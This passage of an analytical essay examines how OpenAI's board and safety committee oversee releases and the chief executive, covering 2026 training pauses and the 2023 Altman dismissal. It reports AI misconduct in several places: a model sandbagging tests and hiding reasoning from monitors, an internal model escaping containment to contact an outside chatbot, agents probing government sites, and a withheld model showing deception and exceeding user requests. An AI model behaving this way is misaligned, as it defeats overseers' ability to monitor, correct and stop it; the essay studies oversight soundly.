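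This can happen without anyone lying. The executive may believe the safeguards are at 5 because the staff do, and the staff may believe it because their tests are poor. Before the July attack, OpenAI's staff underestimated what their prototype could do, so an honest briefing would have misled the SSC.

Better models may make such mistakes more common. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. The model could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, though OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly when testers had told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI added that in other tests Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than the older model. Still, a board that relies on test results has to consider whether the model was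 trying to do well, and directors can hardly check that by reading a report.

### Who stopped what in 2026

OpenAI made four large decisions about pausing, releasing or withholding models between July and September 2026.

| Date | Decision | Who explained it | The SSC's part, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Pause some training for two weeks; hold the largest run until 28 August | The company | Received briefings on new security controls; oversaw the review of the attack |
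| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | The company | None mentioned |
| 25 September | Pause training, testing and some use of the most capable models | The company | None mentioned |
| 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None mentioned |

No announcement named the person who decided. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes such decisions, so Altman or someone acting for him most likely made each one. The SSC may have done more than OpenAI disclosed, especially before the release of Astra.

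#### The summer pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then let the work resume in stages, starting with safety research. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" and regularly briefing the SSC on the controls and their effects. The committee also oversaw the company's review of the attack. Management thus seems to have chosen the controls and kept the directors informed, and being informed is the weakest power in the first table. The committee may have asked for more in private, but on the public evidence it did not decide what should stop.

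The Astra part of the slowdown had a different cause. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model's possible Critical rating prompted the pause in internal work. A rule written in advance therefore had some influence on the decision, even though management interpreted the rule.

#### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the hardest test so far of who decides on a release, because it was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, in this case for cybersecurity, and the company badly wanted to sell it. Brockman called it a "generational leap" and said he thought OpenAI might have reached artificial general intelligence with it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

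On 1 September, two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The published case for release included figures that a director could use. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, against 59% for its predecessor. In other tests, OpenAI planted tempting security targets around a very difficult task. The older model went after them in 56% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

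A careful committee could have approved the release on these figures or asked for more time. The refusal rate means that roughly one trick in twelve got past the model itself, leaving other safeguards to catch it. OpenAI had also become less able to monitor Astra's reasoning, which made the model's good behaviour harder to confirm. The SSC can require measures such as limiting access to testers, but OpenAI did not say whether the committee had required that limit, approved the release or discussed the release at all. If the approval right works as the California memorandum suggests, the directors must at least have had the chance to object.

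OpenAI required Astra and similar models to go through a "blocking" test of their alignment before staff could use them. This internal check made waiting the default and was stricter than the SSC's published powers. But it belongs to management, which can presumably change it.

#### The September pause

On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. A policy of stopping by default works only if the shutdown mechanism does, and a board that orders a halt likewise depends on others to carry it out.

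OpenAI announced the pause five days later. It covered training, testing and the use of its most capable models with tools. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also decided to stop training the model that had escaped and start a new run. Nothing in either report suggests that resuming needed the directors' consent, although "we" could include them.

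#### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model would not appear, OpenAI confirmed the report. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers.

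News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. The distinction matters less for a management decision than it would for a board decision, because management could reverse either decision without asking anyone, unless the SSC had adopted it.

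### What a voluntary halt can and cannot prove

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's tests can find a fault serious enough to stop a launch, and that researchers' concerns can reach the people who decide. The company had also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release over the summer but still launched it on 3 September. Directors will have a recent counterexample the next time a chief executive tells them that the company cannot accept a delay, which makes a future veto somewhat easier to use.

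The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence of whether the board could have stopped the model against management's wishes, because nobody has reported that management wanted to go ahead. Suppose an AI company with a strong safety committee would shelve such a model 90% of the time, and one with a weak committee but cautious managers would do so 80% of the time. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely should raise the probability of a strong committee only from 50% to 53% after hearing of the halt. If the observer then learns that management asked to release the model and the committee refused, and this would happen 20% of the time at the first company and 1% at the second, the probability rises to 95%.

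Management also had other reasons to stop in September. It had suspended training three days earlier, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Companies were under pressure to answer for their models' behaviour, the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Altman had publicly supported slowing down. This doesn't make the safety concerns insincere, but the pressures could ease, and the same managers might then judge a similar model differently.

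Outsiders also cannot assume they hear about every halt. OpenAI confirmed this one after a newspaper reported it, and the two delays Kolter described became public only because a lawyer could question him under oath. Both halts that would reflect well on the directors and releases they should have stopped may therefore remain secret.

A board's power is better judged by who can end a halt than by who announced it. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place. If the SSC had ordered that halt, management would have needed to satisfy the directors before restarting. When a halt is voluntary, management sets the condition for restarting and decides when that condition has been met.

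Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual public report it promised the attorneys general, when and how the SSC has used its authority. For each major model, OpenAI could give the planned release date, the date the committee received the test results, anything the committee asked for, and the actual release date. It could leave out technical details an attacker might use and publish the entry after the model's release.

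## Candour, and what a board can do once it stops believing the chief executive

OpenAI's safety committee can ask for more data about a model it knows is coming, but not about one nobody has mentioned. Directors therefore depend on the chief executive's candour, which means both not lying and volunteering what they would want to know, including things they would never think to ask about.

Suppose the directors ask whether the safety panel has approved a new model, and the chief executive truthfully says it has, but doesn't mention that a partner ran an earlier version for a month without approval. The answer is true but leaves the directors with a false impression. A workable test of candour is whether a sensible director who later heard the fact from someone else would think the board should have heard it first. Candour also involves picking out what matters, because no executive can report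 everything and a 2,000-page file can hide a problem as well as silence can.

The law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Directors who have concluded that the chief executive's reports are unreliable can hardly claim that protection, so they can't carry on as before.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

Toner gave her first long account of Altman's 2023 dismissal in a podcast interview in May 2024. Two years later, she, McCauley and Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether they were right about Altman.

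The best-known complaint concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell interview* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated this under oath, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but on this point her account matches Toner's. In Altman's defence, OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly and hardly anyone foresaw its success, so he may have thought it too small to mention.

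The OpenAI Startup Fund is harder to dismiss as too small to report to the board. Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, which surprised the directors when they found out. He replied that he did not benefit from it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner's complaint, which applies even if he made nothing, was that he had presented himself as an independent director. It was up to the other directors to decide whether owning the fund compromised his independence, and they could not do that without knowing about it.

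Altman was more open about Helion, the fusion company. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported that he and Brockman told the board about their financial interests and did not vote on a proposed energy deal. Zilis was still uneasy, because the deal seemed "super out of left field" compared with others the board had considered. When an executive declares a conflict, directors learn who stands to gain, but not whether the company would have wanted the deal otherwise.

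Toner testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information" about the safety risks of OpenAI's products. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said. The main examples are the disputed claims about the Deployment Safety Board and the test in India, which the directors heard about from an employee.

The last dispute concerned Toner herself. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman told her he was concerned about its content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He had some grounds for complaint. Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss Altman, said in his deposition that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). A chief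 executive may openly ask a board to consider removing a director, but Toner alleges that Altman lied to other directors to push her out when they were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

### How small incidents add up

Toner said that Altman could offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for every incident, and that after years of this all four directors who dismissed him had stopped believing him. In court she called it a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial testimony*). McCauley similarly described "repeated crisis events" and reports of a toxic culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, according to Piedmont Exedra. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

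A board can reasonably lose trust in a chief executive after several incidents, even if no single one justifies it. Suppose a director initially sees a 5% chance that the chief executive habitually misleads the board. Five independent incidents follow, each twice as likely if the director's suspicion is right as it would be if the company were merely disorganised. One incident would raise the director's estimate to just under 10%, but all five raise it to 63%.

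The estimate depends on the five reports being independent. If they all come from one colleague, or from one repeated misunderstanding, they may deserve no more weight than two separate incidents, in which case the estimate should be only 17%. A director who already suspects the executive is also more likely to notice incidents that fit the suspicion than the many occasions when the executive reported accurately.

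### Sutskever's memos

Much of the board's written evidence came through Sutskever. He testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). After he raised his concerns with the independent directors, one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

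Sutskever said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman had come from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever had not asked Jason Kwon, whose legal opinion was in dispute, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had also written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, apparently after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has since said that it asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and did not fire him.

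These gaps do not show that the memo was wrong. Murati later described the GPT-4 Turbo episode under oath from her own knowledge, and Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view. But he also said he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters, and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". The directors relied heavily on evidence from Murati, who by her own testimony wanted Altman to stay, and they might have asked her why.

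Some of the evidence came from people other than her. Toner had discovered the missing panel approvals herself, and the directors knew firsthand what they had not been told about ChatGPT. Amodei had also kept notes on Altman while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that The New Yorker described the collected memos of Sutskever, Amodei and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

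Like Amodei and Murati, Sutskever now runs a competitor to OpenAI. But when he testified, he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a large financial reason not to damage the company.

### Altman's replies

Altman denied that he was dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I think so", and later called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He disagreed with the witnesses who said he had lied to or misled them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he would not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying "I was not trying to deceive the board." He criticised how the directors had handled his removal and called the events an "incredible betrayal".

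He had conceded more in a blog post a month earlier, writing that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. An executive who avoids conflict may tell each person what they want to hear without planning to deceive anyone. This could explain much of what the witnesses described, though it would hardly explain an attempt to remove a director by lying about her.

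Whether Altman intended to mislead anyone matters a lot in judging him, but less in deciding whether a board can rely on his reports. Directors cannot base a release decision on an executive's reports if those reports repeatedly leave them with false beliefs, whatever the cause. Intent matters more when the board chooses a remedy, because written reports and clearer procedures may fix confusion, but an executive determined to deceive will look for ways around them.

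Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that they had found him forthcoming. They may have been right, but a director who hears mainly what the chief executive chooses to report cannot easily tell whether those reports are complete. Toner's board had taken years to reach its less favourable view.

### The argument that only dismissal remains

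In December 2023 Toner said that the dismissal was about the board's ability to supervise the company and not about slowing its work, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*. In the 2024 interview she called the loss of trust "completely unworkable" for a board. One can set out the reasoning behind this as an argument:

1. Every measure short of dismissal relies on reports that the chief executive controls.
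2. The board has good reason to doubt those reports.
3. The board cannot check them at a cost it can bear.
4. Dismissal is therefore the only measure left.

The claim about lesser measures is too sweeping, because directors can see some breaches for themselves. If the board forbids public releases without its consent, directors can see when an unauthorised product goes on sale. If a bank needs two directors' signatures for a large payment, the board does not have to rely on the chief executive's word. But directors cannot directly see a partner's private test, a team's share of the chips or the quality of a safety evaluation. Toner said that Altman was the board's main source of information about the company, so for matters like these the claim was largely true in 2023.

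The directors' doubts seem reasonable on the evidence they had, but a board can still use some reports from an executive it distrusts. It can usually believe an admission that a test went badly, because the admission goes against the executive's interests. Reassuring reports lose their value, and a board deciding whether to release a model needs those reports because it has to know that the safeguards work.

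Cost is the weakest part of the argument, at least for false statements. Suppose management makes 100 factual claims to the board each quarter and five are false. An auditor who checks ten at random each quarter has a 42% chance of catching at least one false claim, and an 88% chance over a year. An executive who knew this would be more careful. However, checking the claims in a report will never reveal what the executive left out, and ChatGPT's launch and the ownership of the startup fund were both omissions. To catch omissions, the directors need someone who knows what is happening inside the company and does not depend on the chief executive.

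Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A board can put a chief executive on leave while outside lawyers investigate, which gives it time to question witnesses openly. Dismissal also leaves the next chief executive in control of the same reports, so the directors will again have little way of knowing whether the new one is more honest.

### Sources the chief executive does not control

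The main objection to the argument is that a board can build its own sources of information. Five such sources would each have alerted OpenAI's board to some of the incidents there.

A head of safety who reports to the directors would meet the board regularly without the chief executive, who could not dismiss them or set their pay alone. Such an officer would probably have corrected the claim about the GPT-4 features on the spot, and would probably have known that ChatGPT was about to launch, but would have had no reason to know who owned the startup fund. A chief executive could weaken the post by understaffing it, by excluding its holder from meetings where launches are planned, or by proposing a loyal colleague for the job. The board should choose the person itself and guarantee them access to launch plans.

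Internal auditors check whether the company did what it was supposed to do, and report to a committee of directors. They could have found out who owned the fund from its legal papers, and could have checked the safety panel's approvals against the list of models in use. They usually review events afterwards, when it is too late to stop a launch, but they can still reveal a pattern of behaviour. An executive can limit them by excluding safety from their remit or by settling sensitive matters in unrecorded conversations.

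Outside evaluators can tell directors whether a model is dangerous, but most of the incidents were about who had approved what and who knew about it. An evaluator would have helped with the ChatGPT launch only if its contract had required a test before every public launch and a report sent straight to the board. Management can weaken the arrangement by giving access late, supplying a less capable version of the model, or hiring whichever evaluator asks the fewest questions. Directors can avoid the last problem by hiring the evaluator themselves.

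**Protected reporting by staff** would have caught more than any other channel. An employee knew about the Indian test when the board did not, and Murati and Sutskever had concerns long before the independent directors saw any screenshots. Employees need to believe that speaking up won't ruin them. Hetzner reported that OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing their vested shares. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. The agreements may still have kept people quiet. In a small team, an executive can also guess who made an anonymous report. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the board needs an investigator as well as a hotline.

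Each quarter the chief executive could sign a certification that the board has heard about every planned release, every use of a model without the required safety review, and every financial interest an executive holds in a related business. An omission would then be a false statement that an auditor could check, although the signature alone would not reveal it. There would also be less room for a later dispute about misunderstandings. If Murati, the technology chief, and Kwon, the general counsel, had also been required to sign, they would have had to compare their accounts of GPT-4 Turbo first. Executives can weaken certifications with phrases such as "to the best of my knowledge", or by defining a release so narrowly that a research preview does not count.

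The channels work much better together than alone, because one will often catch what another misses. An executive might keep the head of safety out of a meeting, but an engineer who attended could report it. Together the channels would cost very little compared with an AI company's spending on chips, so a board with a year or two can afford to check its chief executive. A board with only a few weeks is much less likely to manage it, because it has to hire people, agree on their access and win the confidence of the staff, and the chief executive will notice all of this.

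### Whether limits could have replaced the dismissal in 2023

OpenAI's four dissenting directors had enough votes to impose formal limits on Altman at any ordinary meeting. Several of their complaints suggest an obvious rule.

| Complaint | Possible limit | How the directors would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | No public release without a board vote | They would see the product |
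| The Indian test | No use by a partner without written safety approval | From staff, or from the partner |
| The startup fund | No related business in an executive's name without board consent | From the company's lawyers or public filings |
| The dispute over Toner's seat | No discussion of a director's removal except with the whole board | By comparing notes |

The directors could have policed the first and last of these rules without Altman's help. If he had broken a clear written limit, they could also have pointed to the breach, instead of asking employees to accept a judgement about his character, as they did in November. They might not have needed to dismiss him if he had kept to the limits.

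The board had already tried milder steps than dismissal. It objected to how OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Toner said the directors had been trying to improve the company's processes in the months before they dismissed Altman. They had some success, since she testified that the Deployment Safety Board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time. But in the reported testimony, neither she nor McCauley described a formal order that Altman then disobeyed. Schizer, Musk's paid expert, testified that a board must not tolerate a chief executive who falsely says a model needs no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts, and a board can refuse to tolerate such conduct without dismissing the chief executive.

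The directors say that limits would have given Altman warning. Toner said the directors believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he suspected what they were discussing, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever did not send Altman the memo because he thought Altman would "just find a way" to make the discussions disappear. He sent it to the independent directors in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak.

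This fear was more reasonable than it may sound, because the four directors other than Altman and Brockman were the smallest possible majority on a board of six. If one of them had changed sides, the board would have been deadlocked. Sutskever had recently supported removing Toner, and if he had done so again, Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote to remove her. If the directors had announced new limits in October, they might have lost the power to enforce them by December.

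That is a good reason for acting quickly, but it doesn't explain why the board hadn't adopted such rules earlier. ChatGPT's launch gave the directors a simple and fairly uncontroversial reason to require notice of releases, almost a year before the dispute over Toner's paper. By November 2023 imposing limits would have been risky, though probably less risky than dismissal, since Altman and the employees would have had less reason to fight them. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

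### How distrust feeds itself

An executive who expects the directors to interfere tells them less, as the model of friendly boards predicts. The directors then learn important facts by accident and start to wonder what else they have missed. They secretly check what the executive tells them and meet without the executive. An executive who finds out will share even less, and may approach the directors one at a time to see who can be won over. If the directors hear different things in these conversations, they have another reason to be suspicious.

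Both sides at OpenAI held discussions in secret. Altman talked privately with Sutskever about Toner's possible departure, while the independent directors discussed Altman's future without telling him. Each side could defend its secrecy by pointing to what the other was doing or might do.

Secrecy also weakened the board's evidence. Kwon could have said what legal advice he had given on GPT-4 Turbo, and Lightcap could have confirmed or denied the story about Y Combinator, but questions to either might have got back to Altman. Altman could have answered the accusations, and some of his answers might have been good. A board that investigates in secret can question only the people it already trusts, who are likely to share its suspicions. Secrecy does not explain every gap, however. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not checked a claim about Brockman with Brockman, Sutskever said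 it had not occurred to him.

The directors also had few other people to ask. Sutskever said that before the autumn of 2023 he did not interact often with Toner or McCauley, and that he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Part-time directors often have little contact with staff, which does little harm while they trust the chief executive. Once they lose that trust, they have no ordinary reason to call an engineer, who would have little reason to answer frankly anyway.

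A board can make such contact routine before it has anything to investigate. If directors meet the head of safety alone every month from a chief executive's first day, nobody will take a meeting as an accusation. A first meeting requested a week after a quarrel would look like one.

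## Dismissal as the threat behind every other power

A chief executive who dislikes the directors' monthly meetings with the head of safety can tell the head of safety to stop attending. The directors can order the meetings to resume, but most employees take their instructions from the executive. Spending limits and release vetoes have the same weakness. If the executive ignores them, the directors can go to court, which is slow, or replace the executive. These milder powers therefore depend on the executive believing that open defiance could lead to dismissal.

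### How likely dismissal has to be

Suppose an executive would gain 10 by releasing a model that the safety committee has blocked, and would lose 100 by losing the job for good. The executive sees a 50% chance that the board would respond by dismissing them, and a chance s that the dismissal would last. The expected loss is 0.5 × s × 100, which exceeds the gain once s is above 20%. A failed dismissal might help the executive, because the directors who attempted it may have to resign. If their resignation is worth 10 to the executive, s has to be above 27%.

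A board that would lose most fights over dismissing the chief executive can therefore still deter defiance, as long as the executive thinks it is willing to start one. If the executive puts the chance of an attempt at only 10%, even a dismissal certain to last would just cancel out the gain from defiance.

The directors also need enough votes to make dismissal a credible threat. Sutskever said in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that removing Altman "was not feasible" until several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". For most of the time he was considering removing Altman, he therefore could not credibly threaten to do so.

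According to the New Yorker article that Zvi quotes, Altman had also informally promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would step down as chief executive if both of them asked. Altman disputed parts of the magazine's account, but all three men confirmed that the understanding existed. The promise didn't help remove him in 2023, because only Sutskever wanted him to go.

### Five days in November 2023

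On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document along with other exhibits from Musk's lawsuit.

The board told Altman of its decision on a video call the next day and then published it. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but it gave no examples. It predicted a "seamless transition" under Murati and said that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job. Brockman quit instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). By that evening, Michigan Public (2023) was calling Altman's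 exit "mostly unexplained".

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, heard of the plan moments before the board carried it out. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues. Nadella testified that hiring them might have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News.

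Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was close to completing a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner disagreed, saying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Robison reported that an OpenAI lawyer told Toner she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. McCauley testified that the directors were also hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according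 to Piedmont Exedra.

Sutskever said that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

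By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Shear held the post from 19 to 21 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The board announced that it stood by its decision, and said more plainly than on Friday that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company.

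More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, then signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft subsidiary. Murati's name came first, and by early Monday Sutskever had signed too. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back.

Under the deal, Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor and Summers joined him, and the company agreed to an outside review. WIRED reported that Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

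### What the testimony changed

The trial showed that Murati's complaints had helped persuade the directors to dismiss Altman, although in 2023 she had appeared loyal to him throughout. Toner was bitter that Murati never told her team about her role. Field reported that Toner thought Murati was waiting to see who would win and did not realize that her own support could decide the outcome.

Murati's own account is more consistent than that suggests. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related", that she wanted Altman to stay, and that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times reported that she also feared OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A person can criticise a manager at length without wanting the board to dismiss them. The directors seem to have taken her evidence against Altman as a sign that she would help replace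 him. Instead, she exchanged 78 text messages with him in 14 hours about whether he could return, and she had apparently rehired him.

Sutskever also testified that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", correcting a 2025 newspaper article that said he expected them to cheer. He deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and at first did not know about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He changed sides because he thought the company "would be destroyed" otherwise, not because he had decided that Altman was honest.

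Microsoft's offer affected the other directors too. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

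WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman. The board had lost trust in him and was not acting out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors' complaints about skipped safety reviews are consistent with this finding because they were mainly about whether Altman had told them the truth.

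The lawyers were more critical of how the directors had acted. The board had dismissed Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It had not expected to destabilise the company. Its announcement had described "a deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with these findings.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Directors may dismiss a chief executive even when they have no obligation to, so this finding does not clear him, though many people took it that way. Nor does it settle whether the dismissal was wise.

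Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions, because OpenAI published only the summary. People close to the review later said nobody had written a full report and the lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Taylor said the briefings made a written report unnecessary. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage Zvi quotes. Some employees thought the investigators had looked too narrowly at the events of that week. Lawyers involved replied that the review had been independent and comprehensive. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

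Law firms sometimes avoid putting their findings in writing to limit a company's legal exposure. A director who joins years later then cannot look up what the investigators found, and a chief executive cannot tell from the record what conduct would justify dismissal next time.

### The board's choice in numbers

Suppose that keeping an executive whom the board cannot restrain is worth 60 to the mission. Dismissal is worth 80 if the staff stay and 10 if they leave. If p is the probability that they stay, dismissal is the better choice when:

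80p + 10(1 − p) > 60

This simplifies to 70p > 50, so p has to be above 5/7, or about 71%.

An executive might be deterred by a much smaller chance of permanent dismissal, such as the 27% in the earlier example. But a board that saw a 50% chance of making the dismissal permanent would do better to keep the executive, and an executive who knew this would have little to fear. The threat therefore works only if the chance of success is high enough for the directors to carry it out.

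The table shows how staff, investors and successors can change the decision. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Situation | Chance staff stay | Value of dismissal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors expect little reaction | 90% | 73 | Dismiss |
| Staff protest but have nowhere to go together | 75% | 62.5 | Dismiss, narrowly |
| An investor offers everyone a job | 20% | 24 | Keep |
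| The same offer, but a trusted successor asks staff to stay | 50% | 45 | Keep |
| Staff protest, a trusted successor is ready and nobody offers jobs | 85% | 69.5 | Dismiss |

An employee who resigns alone loses colleagues, projects and perhaps a share sale. A job offer to the whole staff has such a large effect because most of those losses disappear if everyone can move together. A successor has the opposite effect, by giving employees a reason to think their colleagues will stay. In November 2023 the directors faced the offer without a successor who could do this.

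These figures also show how a director could reasonably vote to dismiss Altman on Thursday and to bring him back on Tuesday without changing their view of him. WilmerHale found that the board had not foreseen the instability, so the directors presumably began near the top row. By Monday they were closer to the third row.

#### What happens if the staff leave

The value of 10 for an exodus depends on where employees go. If they scattered among many companies, their departure might slow risky work and leave the mission with, say, 30. The board would then need only a 60% chance that they would stay to justify a dismissal. Microsoft's offer would have kept the team together at a company where OpenAI's nonprofit had no authority. This made an exodus both more likely and worse for the mission, which fits Toner's remark about the calculus.

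Directors can also disagree about this number. If a director thinks the company's collapse would be worth 60 or more to the mission, the threat of an exodus is no reason to hold back from dismissing the chief executive. Toner seemed open to that view. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that view would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

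#### Taking the executive back

The board reversed the dismissal before anyone had to leave, an option the formula leaves out. Suppose reversal is worth 50, slightly less than never having tried, because the most critical directors lose their seats. The worst result is then 50 instead of 10, and dismissal is worth attempting if the staff are more than 33% likely to accept it.

But if employees expect the board to back down, they can threaten to leave with little risk to themselves. The 750 people who signed the letter did not have to resign, give up their shares or move to Microsoft. If a board can reverse a dismissal, it risks less by attempting one, but employees can also defeat the attempt more easily.

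### Poor execution or a weak position

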